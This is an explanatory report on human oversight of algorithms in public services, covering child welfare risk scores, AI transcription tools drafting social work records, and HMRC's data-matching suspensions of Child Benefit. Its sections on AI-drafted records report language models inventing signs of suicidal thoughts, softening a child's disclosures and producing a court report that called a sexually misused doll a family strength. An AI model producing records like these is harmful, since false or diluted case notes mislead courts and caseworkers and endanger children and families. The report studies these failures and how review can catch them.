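The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because this was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimated how such a system would have performed. They concluded that workers who had the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and better than they would have done if they had been required to investigate every high score. These estimates rest on modelling, so they are less certain than the finding that injuries fell.

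Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built the tool. The centre also supported the study, which is part of a research programme she helps lead. Grimon and Mills work at other universities and registered the experiment publicly, but independent researchers should still repeat it, given how important the result is.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) gives fuller results from the Northampton trial that Jason Baron described to StateScoop. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little.

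Supervisors in Northampton therefore seem to have acted on high scores more directly than the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial. The increase in foster placements among the highest-scoring cases could reflect better judgement or deference to the score. The fall in repeat reports that Baron described only somewhat supports the first explanation, because reports could also fall when children leave the homes that people were reporting.

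### What caseworkers do when they see a score

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied what teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, said as they sorted incoming reports. The county filmed the meetings, and the researchers transcribed 41 of them, covering 207 referrals. The county had randomly given some teams access to a risk score. None of the researchers had helped to build the tool that produced the scores.

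The teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral. They read the family's history, then the new report, and discussed what to do. The county told them to open the score only after this discussion and then take it into account. If the score matched their decision, they said so and moved on. The researchers never saw a team question a score it agreed with.

Middling scores frustrated the caseworkers, who had to choose between investigating and not investigating. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed how often children with each score later entered care, but the caseworkers didn't discuss those percentages. If they had, they might have put less weight on the highest scores too. A score of 20, the highest possible, meant a 35% chance of removal within two years, so most children with that score would stay at home.

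When a score contradicted a team's view, the team usually explained the score away. Caseworkers argued that the model relied too much on old records, gave certain risk factors the wrong weight, or lacked information about the family's situation. In one neglect case with a score of 19, a caseworker noted that the boy did not seem malnourished, had soap to wash with and had made it home from school. The team dismissed the report. The team may well have been right, because the model had no access to the new report and its score could not reflect these details.

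But some of the criticism was mistaken. The teams saw parents' criminal records and often wrongly assumed that the model used them too. Caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know what the scores meant. Reviewers who misunderstand what data a model uses will miss some of its errors and correct for others that don't exist.

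Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome, both towards further inquiry. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider a child's unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about dismissing an allegation of sexual abuse, and the team alerted colleagues who were already reviewing another report about the child. Across the 207 referrals, they found no significant association between the score and the team's decision, although a sample this small could miss a moderate one.

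The caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings, and the tool was new to them. The county has since updated the tool. The study looks closely at one agency's early use of it, so it cannot show how often workers elsewhere ignore their scores.

### A score available only in the morning

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses another technical problem to study a large county in the western United States. After the county introduced its tool in December 2021, its case management system could show screening teams the score in the morning but not in the afternoon. The data cover 65,436 children named in 37,079 referrals between October 2020 and September 2023. Vaithianathan also builds such tools.

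The reported effects were modest. With the score available, teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the low-risk cases they accepted to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. Their handling of high-risk referrals changed little. The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, even though workers consulted the tool more often over time. Workers may have already learned what they could from it, or they may have opened it out of habit and ignored the score.

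The design is weaker than it first appears. The morning and afternoon teams received somewhat different reports; for instance, the afternoon team received more referrals from medical staff. The paper describes comparing the two groups before and after the tool was introduced, but later explains that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. Its tables also conflict on whether families were reported again within two years. One links use of the tool to fewer repeat reports, and another shows more, at 56% against 51%. The paper is a draft, and these results should count for less than those of the randomised trials.

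A smaller finding bears on automation bias. The tool's screen turned from orange to red when a family's risk passed a fixed threshold. Haim and Vaithianathan compared families just below the threshold with families just above it, whose risk was almost identical. Teams were more likely to investigate the families in red and to choose a formal investigation for them. The workers seem to have responded to the colour more than to the risk, though most of the other colour changes had no such effect.

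### Racial gaps

Many critics of these tools fear that a model trained on past decisions will repeat past discrimination. Oregon's human services department stopped using a screening algorithm partly for this reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues tested this concern in Allegheny County, where more than half of all referrals involve a Black child although 13.5% of the population is Black. They compared 79,725 neglect and other discretionary referrals from before and after the county introduced its tool.

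Before the tool was introduced, a referral involving a Black child was 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than one involving a white child. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among referrals with scores of 18 or more, it narrowed by 6 points, or about 65%. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48%, although this estimate is statistically significant only by a looser standard than researchers normally use.

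The results suggest that the tool added a disproportionate number of high-risk white families to those under investigation, which could narrow the gap even if the county investigated just as many Black families as before. Whether this was an improvement depends on whether the children in the added families needed help.

To assess the decisions, the researchers counted a dismissed referral as a missed case if a child from it entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 15 to 12 per 1,000 referrals for white children and from 30 to 27 for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also fell, by 18% in both groups. Among the highest-scoring referrals, however, more investigations than before ended without a removal. Some of those families may have received useful help, while others may have been investigated needlessly.

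Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the study's three authors, built the Allegheny tool under contract and still work with the county, as the article discloses. The study was not randomised, and it measures missed cases by removals, which are an imperfect measure of harm. As a partial check, the researchers looked at abuse reports that the county must always investigate, where the tool had no influence. Unconfirmed investigations rose in that group, so a general trend does not explain the fall among the other referrals.

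The county's own results are more favourable than those in the 2026 journal article. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that the investigation gap fell by 83% for the highest-risk referrals and the removal gap fell by 73%. The removal figure covers only families whom the county investigated, which may explain some of the difference. The journal article's figures are the better guide.

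Similar caution applies to the 56% reduction in Larimer County, Colorado, that Allegheny's department also cites. The figure probably comes from an earlier version of Grimon and Mills's paper on their trial. In the 2026 version, the estimated reductions in harm gaps are not statistically significant by conventional standards, and only 4% of the children in the sample were Black. Grimon and Mills did find that teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable increase in harm. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in Northampton.

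These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared workers using the tool with the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not. If both are right, Allegheny's racial gap was smaller when workers used the tool than it would have been with workers or the tool alone. The gap did not disappear, and a screening tool could never remove all of it. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which call screeners accounted for at most 19% of the unjustified racial gap in foster care placements. The rest arises elsewhere, including in investigators' decisions.

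### Why the results differ

The counties gave their workers different amounts of freedom. Allegheny's default steers high-scoring referrals towards an investigation, while Haim and Vaithianathan's county had no default. In Allegheny, the overall reduction in the racial gap partly reversed in later years, but it lasted among the high-scoring referrals to which the default usually applied. In the other county, the tool's effects faded. Information alone may lose its influence as workers get used to it, while a default continues to influence decisions whether or not it is a good one.

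It could also matter when workers see the score. In Douglas County, teams had to form a view before seeing it, which protects them against automation bias. But by then they had already settled on their reasons, and the score could only confirm or contradict their view. Seeing the score earlier might help a team notice something it would have missed. No trial has compared the two arrangements, although one would be fairly easy to run.

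Workers also contribute more when they have information the model does not use. The screeners in Allegheny and the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial could read the new allegation, which their models did not use. A reviewer who sees only the score and the records used to calculate it has little basis for disagreeing.

Even a well-informed reviewer may share the model's errors. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* warns that caseworkers' impressions of risk vary widely and that race and gender influence them. In some cases, a worker's opinion may explain most of the variation in which children are removed. A model trained on those removals also learns from those opinions. If a screener and a model both treat poverty as a sign of danger, the screener will approve the model's mistakes about poor families, and will do so more confidently because the two agree.

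Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good decision. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that a policy based on the score would have outperformed workers in the county they studied, whereas Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the score would outperform the algorithm. Haim and Vaithianathan judged decisions by later removals, the outcome the model was built to predict, so their comparison favours the model. Grimon and Mills used harm recorded by hospitals, a measure that better reflects what the public wants from a child protection agency.

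National data are similarly open to interpretation. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) examines 121 counties in eight states that used such tools during investigations. Confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1%, mainly among lower-risk, Hispanic and Black children. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper using national records from 2010 to 2023, also reports fewer confirmed cases after agencies adopted screening algorithms. It attributes the fall to a loss of skill, arguing that workers under time pressure default to the algorithm and stop analysing cases properly. Fewer confirmations could mean that investigators are missing abuse, or that they are wrongly accusing fewer parents. The number of confirmations is not enough to determine which explanation is right or whether workers deferred to the software.

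### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, and a person must approve each one. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through, while one who catches 20% lets 40 through. In either case, the agency could truthfully say that a human had approved every decision.

The reviewer also sees 950 correct proposals and will reject some of them. The table is based on the assumption that rejecting a wrong proposal leads to the right decision and rejecting a correct one leads to a wrong decision.

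| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct proposals rejected | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Careful: catches 80%, rejects 2% of correct proposals | 40 | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| Inattentive: catches 20%, rejects 2% | 10 | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Suspicious: catches 80%, rejects 10% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 105 |

The inattentive reviewer makes things slightly worse than having no reviewer at all. The suspicious one catches as many errors as the careful one but more than doubles the original number of wrong decisions. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

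*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

When 5% of the software's proposals are wrong, human review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong proposal as a correct one. If the software improves until only 1% are wrong, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely. So as the software improves, the reviewer has to get better at telling wrong proposals from correct ones, with fewer errors to learn from.

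Some errors endanger a child, so errors should not all count equally. If letting a wrong proposal through does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the harm score is 500 for the software alone, 419 with the inattentive reviewer, 195 with the suspicious reviewer and 119 with the careful reviewer. With this weighting, any of the three reviewers is better than none. An agency has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before it can judge whether its reviewers are helping.

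An agency also has to find out which of the machine's proposals were wrong, and few can do this reliably. Counting overrides is not enough. The 61% agreement rate in Allegheny shows that staff did not follow the defaults blindly, but not whether they were right to override them.

### Can approval make a bad tool look safe?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Such rules assume that people can recognise and correct a bad recommendation, and Green finds little good evidence that they can. If they cannot, the rule protects nobody but still lets an agency introduce a tool it could not otherwise have justified. When something goes wrong, the worker who approved the decision gets the blame, although others chose the software. Green wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the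 proposed oversight works.

Gaube and colleagues, who support human oversight, also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A call screener with a few minutes for each case, a preselected answer and no explanation of the score would be in roughly this position.

Grimon and Mills's trial is the best reply to Green. Workers in a county agency used an imperfect model without following it blindly, and fewer children went to hospital with injuries. The trial's estimates also suggest that an algorithm acting alone would have done worse than workers using the tool.

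Grimon and Mills's trial is a good answer to the claim that people cannot oversee an algorithm, but it does not justify the rules that Green criticises. Their county would satisfy a rule that merely requires a person to decide, but so would Douglas County, where the teams mostly explained away unwelcome scores, and so would a worker who approved everything. Only the trial showed that the arrangement in Grimon and Mills's county was helping. Green proposes that agencies obtain such evidence before they rely on human approval. He is right on that point, and an agency that offers human approval as a safeguard should have to show how well it works.

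### What makes approval effective

The case for independent information is the strongest. Allegheny's screeners resisted wrong scores when they had other facts, and the teams in the randomised trial seem to have used the score to concentrate on facts it did not cover. But neither study withheld the extra information from some workers for comparison, so the support is indirect.

Researchers have partly tested the authority to refuse an algorithm's recommendation. Workers in Grimon and Mills's trial were completely free to decide, and the estimates suggest that compulsory investigations would not have improved on their choices. In Allegheny, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss a high-risk referral but not to investigate a low-risk one. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit this default with much of the reduction in racial gaps. Both findings can hold, because a worker who must ask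 a supervisor can still refuse. However, a rule that makes investigating easier than dismissing will push cautious staff towards investigating.

Deciding in a group may also help. Grimon and Mills found that the score reduced unequal treatment more when larger teams used it. They did not assign workers to teams at random, so something else about those teams could explain the difference.

Giving reviewers adequate time is sensible, but none of these studies tested it directly. Douglas County's teams took 12 minutes per review, and at that rate a team would need 200 hours to review 1,000 proposals. An agency that expects the software to save most of that time should explain which part of the review it will drop.

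Recording reasons is also only a recommendation. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate high-risk families by default unless the team overrides this and explains why. Someone could then use the explanations to check whether the overrides were sound. But asking for reasons only when workers disagree would make agreement the easier choice, and could encourage the automation bias that the review is meant to prevent. Requiring a short reason for every decision would avoid this, but would take more time.

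Feedback on outcomes is missing in many places where it would be useful. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that before Allegheny had its tool, screeners learned what happened to the families they had investigated or dismissed only in rare cases of a death or near-death. People can hardly improve with so little feedback, and hearing only about the worst missed cases will probably make them more inclined to investigate. No study reviewed here tested whether regular feedback makes screeners better at judging scores.

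Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. One person checks individual outputs as they appear, others monitor the system's performance across many cases and can have it retrained or redesigned, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual rules. This framework is untested, but the fault in Allegheny shows why the second layer is needed. A screener could disregard a strange score for one family without learning that the model's inputs were wrong for others. Only someone with access to the whole system could find the cause and fix it.

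A second check helps most when it does not depend on the first. If two reviewers each independently catch 80% of errors, 50 wrong proposals are reduced to 10 after the first review and 2 after the second. If the second reviewer reads the same file, sees the first reviewer's approval and trusts it, all 10 may get through.

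## What happens when AI drafts the social worker's record?

A call screener who doubts a risk score can check it against the family's file, but this only works if the file is accurate. Large language models now help write these files. Ferguson and Leedham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, point out that social workers' records affect people for the rest of their lives. Managers, judges and other social workers rely on them, often without having met the family.

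### From the visit to the signature

A transcription tool uses speech recognition to turn a recorded conversation into a transcript. A language model then condenses the transcript into a summary with suggested actions, following prompts that the council has agreed. According to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*, the tools can also draft case notes, care plans and statutory assessments, which councils must carry out by law. The social worker edits the draft, signs it off and copies it into the council's case system.

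Mistakes can enter at every step. Speech recognition may get words wrong when someone has a strong accent or a speech impediment. The summary may leave out something important, especially if the prompts don't ask about it. For example, a child's remark that she hates weekends may not fit clearly under prompts about school, health and housing. The model may also add a plausible detail that nobody mentioned. Some social workers dictate notes to the tool after the conversation instead of recording it, so they have no recording of the conversation to check the draft against.

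Suppose a girl tells her social worker that her father "goes mad" when he drinks and once locked her out of the house at night. The AI's draft says "Father can find it hard to manage stress." The sentence isn't clearly false, so the social worker signs the draft. Three months later a colleague takes over the case and writes a risk assessment from the file, which mentions neither the drinking nor the locked door. A court report then draws on both documents, which seem to confirm each other only because the assessment repeats what the first record said.

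Language models can also read the files. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried it was keeping some families in its system for too long. Each family had a service plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger, and caseworkers recorded what happened in casenotes. The researchers used one program to find themes that the plans and casenotes shared. They then used a language model, run locally because the notes were sensitive, to pick out the casenotes relevant to the goals. They compared its choices with labels assigned by hand, then used the model to look for the shared themes in those notes.

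The models could flag progress or a departure from the plan, which might help a caseworker spot unfinished work. They failed when understanding a case required a social worker's judgement, which is where caseworkers most wanted help. For example, a model might find that a father attended his anger management sessions but be unable to tell whether his children are still afraid of him. This would be even harder to tell if an earlier draft had softened what the children said.

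### The court report in Victoria

In September 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT while writing a report to help the Children's Court decide whether a child needed protection. The parents faced charges relating to sexual offences, though not against the child, and the court had already removed the child from their care under interim orders. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes what went wrong.

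The worker's report mentioned that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll as one of the family's strengths, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". Other passages played down the possible long-term effects on the child, and some sentences made no sense.

The team manager reviewed the report and signed it off, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the report's unusual language and poor risk assessment and suspected that ChatGPT was involved. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

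The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing more professional, but denied entering personal information. Colleagues said the worker had shown them how to use ChatGPT and had typed in clients' names while doing so. Nobody could check what the worker had entered, because the department's logs showed who had visited the website but not what they had typed. The regulator concluded that the worker had probably entered names and sensitive details about the child, the parents and a carer, and had therefore disclosed them to OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT.

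Senior staff then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. In 100 of them they found signs that someone might have used ChatGPT, although none of the suspect documents seemed to affect the risk assessment as badly as the court report had. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice. One passage described a filthy family home in detail, including empty pizza boxes, a "musty odor" and overflowing "trash cans". The American wording suggests that a model wrote the passage, but someone reading the file can't tell whether the worker saw what it describes.

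The department had general policies on privacy and technology, but at the time of the incident it had no specific rules on generative AI and had trained only managers and leaders in its risks. The regulator found serious breaches of two privacy principles, which require reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it. The department had since issued guidance telling staff not to enter case information into generative AI tools, but the regulator decided guidance alone was not enough for child protection.

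In September 2024, the regulator ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use these tools for work, block 15 named tools, scan regularly for similar ones and block Microsoft 365 Copilot. The department also had to notify the regulator as it completed each step and submit four progress reports by September 2026. The blocks must remain until 5 November 2026, unless the regulator agrees to lift them earlier.

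The department accepted that it had breached the principles but called the case an isolated incident. That is hard to believe, because its own staff had found 100 suspect cases. Nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees had also visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. When the department asked them how they used such tools, only ten replied.

### What goes wrong in British records

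British councils buy transcription tools and train staff to use them, which avoids some of the problems in Victoria. The tools usually work from a real conversation, so staff can compare the draft with what was said. But the tools still make serious mistakes.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies how AI affects society, did 39 interviews about AI transcription tools between spring and autumn 2025. Most were with social workers in adult or children's services who had used the tools. The researchers also interviewed senior managers and experts from industry and universities. The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on care law. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings in a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care*.

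In the most alarming example, a tool added signs of suicidal thoughts to a record, although nobody had mentioned them in the conversation. The social worker noticed and removed the passage. If it had stayed in the record, a colleague might have treated it as part of the person's history, and a court might have considered it when deciding whether that person could care for a child.

Other drafts contained the wrong names. Some included details about pets or the weather when the social worker wanted the record to focus on a child's distress at their parents' arguments. One social worker said the way her tool referred to children was "horrific", and she spent a lot of time correcting it.

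None of the interviewees said that errors had remained in their own records, but some had seen apparent AI errors in their colleagues' records, so some were probably overestimating how well they checked their own work. The interviews can't establish how common these errors are, but they show that the problem isn't limited to staff secretly using a chatbot.

### How much time do the tools save?

Many social workers like these tools for good reasons. Some of Bruff's interviewees said they could now work close to normal hours for the first time in years. Neurodivergent staff found the tools particularly helpful, and several people said they could pay more attention in meetings because they were no longer taking notes. Interviewees' estimates of the time saved ranged from two or three minutes here and there to half the time they spent writing documents. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing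 trust* cites the British prime minister's claim that AI could "almost halve" the time spent on paperwork. That is close to the highest estimate in the interviews, so it is probably not typical.

The largest specific figure for time saved comes from Dumfries and Galloway, a council in rural Scotland that uses the software. The council found that its children and families staff worked an average of nine hours' unpaid overtime a week. It then tried Magic Notes, a transcription tool made by Beam, in its adult protection team. Stephen Morgan, who runs the council's social work services, told the CELCIS webinar that the pilot saved "up to nine hours a week on average", which leaves it unclear whether nine hours was the average or the maximum.

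The council has since trained 1,100 staff, of whom about 300 use the tool regularly. Morgan planned to repeat the original survey after a full year of use. The repeat survey would be more informative than the pilot, but the council would still be evaluating its own project.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research body, evaluated Magic Notes in three English councils between April and September 2024. They analysed usage and feedback from 91 staff and interviewed 11 of them. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that practitioners felt the tool improved their direct work with people. Practitioners also found inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions in the drafts, which sometimes took a long time to correct. The evaluation is better evidence than a council's own figures, but it still relies partly on what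 staff said, and it covers adult care.

The time saved also depends on how carefully people check the draft. Suppose a case note takes 40 minutes to write by hand. A social worker who skims the AI draft for two minutes saves 38 minutes, while one who spends 35 minutes checking it line by line saves five. Bruff heard from people at both extremes, including some who checked so carefully that they saved no time. A council that measures only hours saved could reward the least careful checking.

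It is also unclear how much of the saved time goes to families. One social worker told the institute that she now had time to message children and ask about their day at school. Morgan said his council would not use the saved time to give staff more cases, but he knew some other areas had done so. Families may benefit indirectly when staff use the time to stop working unpaid evenings, if their social worker is less exhausted and stays in the job. But according to CASCAIDr's summary of the institute's report, nobody has yet reliably linked these tools to better outcomes for the people in care.

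### Why a draft is harder to check than a score

A risk score is a single number that a screener can compare with the rest of the evidence. An AI-drafted record may contain a hundred statements, nearly all of them true. Checking them is tedious but possible. Omissions are harder to catch, because the social worker has to remember what was left out without any reminder from the draft.

Checking the AI's draft becomes harder as memories of the visit fade. By Friday, a social worker who made ten visits during the week may not remember which child mentioned a locked door. Reading a fluent account may also make it harder to recall anything the account leaves out. A recording would help, but replaying an hour-long conversation takes another hour.

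In *Scribe and prejudice* (2026), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that subtle bias is harder to spot than a plain error. Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026) mentions a study in which some models' summaries played down women's needs. A social worker checking one summary might miss this kind of bias because it is much easier to see across many summaries.

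Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) point out in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* that writing a record is also part of deciding what to do. A social worker who has to explain why a child is safe at home may realise while writing that the evidence is weak. That weakness is easier to miss if a draft already contains a confident explanation. Some of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace study use the tool only to record the conversation and write the report themselves, which saves less time but keeps writing as part of how they decide.

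The doll error in Victoria should have been relatively easy to catch because the report contradicted itself, but the worker and the manager both missed it. An omission usually leaves no contradiction, and a manager who wasn't at the visit can't check the draft against their own memory.

### Which checks do agencies require?

Social workers are usually required to review the draft and take responsibility for it, but there is little agreement about what a proper review involves. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors. Green's warning about who gets the blame also applies here, especially when staff have had little training.

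Some councils go further and ban the tools for statutory assessments, safeguarding or decisions about a person's mental capacity. Others allow them if the person consents and a social worker checks the result. Some police forces prohibit AI transcription in joint meetings with social workers and children, so the rules can depend on who attends.

In Dumfries and Galloway, managers check records a second time to make sure they are personal to the child and don't look as though AI wrote them. The first aim is sensible, but the second could make errors harder to notice. The lawyer in Victoria became suspicious partly because the language was so strange, and editing a draft to sound more human removes that warning without necessarily correcting the facts. The Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendation to make AI-generated records clearly identifiable is better, because a judge or a new social worker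 would then know to ask how someone had checked them.

Kingston Council in London receives a weekly summary of staff feedback on Magic Notes. According to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*, the summary helps the council and Beam adjust the templates and identify where staff need more training. It's a good way to address recurring errors that staff notice, but it can't identify errors they miss.

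Meers and colleagues asked 1,127 carers in England to consider a care assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of checking. The carers rated the version that didn't mention checking much worse on almost every measure. They considered the checked version more transparent than handwritten notes, but worse for privacy and for treating someone as a person. Their approval depended on the social worker checking the summary, and they presumably imagined a more careful check than a two-minute skim.

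The Ada Lovelace interviews and the Dumfries figures do not show how many errors social workers catch before they sign. Parker argues that human review needs evaluating. A council could do this with actors and a scripted visit, so that no real record was at risk. Evaluators would invent a detail, leave out a fact and soften a statement in each draft, then count how many of these errors the social workers found. If some social workers checked the draft the same day and others a week later, the test would also show how delay affects the number of errors they find.

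## What happens when software stops or pays a family's benefits?

An error in a social worker's file harms a family only when someone relies on it. Benefits agencies rely on other organisations' records every day and can stop a family's money because of them. In a well-documented recent case, HMRC suspended families' Child Benefit using data matching, not a trained model. The National Audit Office examined the scheme in June 2026 and found that HMRC had stopped payments to more eligible families than necessary after removing an important check.

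Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each other child. After the first claim, a parent may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16. If the family moves abroad without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years. HMRC had no reliable way to find these families, so in 2021 it began discussing travel data with the Home Office, which runs Britain's borders.

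### A successful pilot

In 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline data and sent back the details of 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. It warned HMRC that the data could not prove where anyone lived. Most of the data came from passenger details that airlines submit before a flight, and Britain does not collect border control data when people leave.

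Experienced staff therefore reviewed the matches before contacting anyone. They checked payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. This took some judgement, because a company pension or a job with an international employer can look like British employment. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove where they lived.

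HMRC found 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments and that a full scheme would save £14 for every £1 spent, when the government usually expects at least £3. HMRC took the high share of ineligible claims as support for suspending payments before making enquiries, but 1,411 eligible families had their payments suspended during the pilot.

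### What changed in the rollout

HMRC had planned to run the full scheme with tax credits staff, who were used to this kind of work, but they were not available in time and it hired temporary staff instead. Managers considered the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process. A parent with a steady job in Britain would now lose the benefit before anyone looked for evidence of the job.

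HMRC also lengthened the letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, who it believes were the majority. The new letter had over 70 questions across 14 pages, compared with 14 questions on the pilot's form. Some of the extra questions were meant to establish who kept their rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but HMRC sent them to every traveller in this group, whatever their nationality. Parents had to supply bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a letter from a GP.

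The rollout also accidentally used Home Office data going back five years, whereas the pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as before. Some parents had to explain an apparent absence that ended before their child was born.

A cross-government board had to approve the wider use of the travel data. At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff decided to move the payroll check and change the letter. The board gave its final approval in July based on results from the original process, without hearing about either change. The board's remit covered data sharing, and HMRC considered the rest an internal matter. No single senior official at HMRC was responsible for the scheme.

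The rollout began in August 2025. By the end of October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in each, and in the busiest week it opened 5,240. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff carried out every suspension themselves and followed guidance. But those staff worked without the payroll records that might have given them a reason not to suspend.

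### Families the records got wrong

One mother in north-east England had booked a family trip to Portugal in 2023 but was too ill to travel and spent eight weeks in hospital. Two years later, HMRC stopped her benefit and told her it might reclaim past payments. She had worked for the same company for 30 years, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*, so the payroll check would probably have cleared her. It would not have helped a lecturer from the Isle of Wight who never checked in for her flight to Mexico, because she was self-employed.

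The data had an obvious gap in Northern Ireland, where many people use Dublin airport and cross the land border, which has no passport checks. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a mother who flew from Belfast to Italy for a short break and came home through Dublin. The Home Office had no record of her return. Marks, HMRC's chief executive, reported that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible. That is 90%, compared with about 60% across the whole rollout.

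### Why the published error rates differ

The National Audit Office said in its press release that HMRC had suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants, but its full report supports a figure of about 14,000. HMRC confirmed 8,829 claimants as eligible after an enquiry and cleared another 5,327 when it finally checked the payroll records. The lower figure appears to leave out the second group, although HMRC had suspended their payments too.

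The same problem affects comparisons with the pilot. HMRC's figure of 61% ineligible in the pilot excludes people whom the payroll check had already removed, whereas the rollout's enquiries included such people. The table uses the National Audit Office's figures, and the bottom right percentage is calculated from them.

| Ineligible claimants as a share of: | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
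| All matches investigated | 54% | 38% |
| Matches left after the payroll check | 61% | 49% |

Measured with the same denominator, the share of ineligible claimants fell by 12 or 16 percentage points, a large drop. The 61% and 38% figures have different denominators, so comparing them would make the rollout look worse than it was.

The share of claimants found ineligible also depended on the date of the count, because ineligible cases took longer to close. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* correctly reported that only 4.3% of the claimants had proved ineligible by the end of December 2025, but by July 2026 the share was 39%. HMRC's own estimate was too high. In mid-November 2025, it told the Cabinet Office that it still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible.

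HMRC's interim figures caused more confusion. It told MPs that it had resumed payments to 17,048 claimants by the end of December, as Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported. Its later table gives only 12,800 confirmed as eligible at that date. HMRC may have resumed some payments before deciding whether the claimant was eligible. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents, HMRC wrote in March that checked figures showed the exercise was more effective than its interim reports had suggested.

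Even the final figures are an imperfect record of who was living in Britain. HMRC stopped paying claimants who did not reply, so the "ineligible" group presumably includes some parents who missed the letter or felt unable to deal with it. From the autumn, HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of the "eligible" group may have been abroad. The number of ineligible claimants fell from about 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July as HMRC reconsidered decisions that parents challenged.

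HMRC's savings figure of £60 million is also an estimate, down from the £128 million it originally assumed for the year. The £60 million works out at about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or more than two and a half years of benefit for a family with two children, so it depends on how long HMRC would otherwise have kept paying. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of £63. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything, so this total is a poor measure of the harm.

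### The 2026 restart

HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025 and began checking the payroll records of everyone whose child benefit it had suspended. The House of Commons Treasury Committee described HMRC's approach as "cavalier", and the committee's chair called the earlier decision to drop the checks a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

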